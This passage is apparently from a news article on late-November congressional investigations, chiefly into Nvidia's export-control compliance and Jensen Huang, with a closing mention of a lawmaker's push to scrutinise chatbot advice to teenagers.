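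However, most of the investigations members announced in late November were on other subjects. The newest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker, from 22 and 23 November, concern Nvidia's compliance with US export controls and the return of Jensen Huang as its chief executive. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into the company and the Commerce Department. Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey also wanted answers from Huang, and Kim called for him and two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath.

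Several Republicans were asking similar questions about Nvidia. Three House committees had arranged to interview Huang on 1 December, before Democrats had any new powers. This suggests that the majority party will investigate a technology company when it sees a national security threat. Jayapal will have to persuade her own party's new chairs that the advice chatbots give teenagers deserves the same attention.
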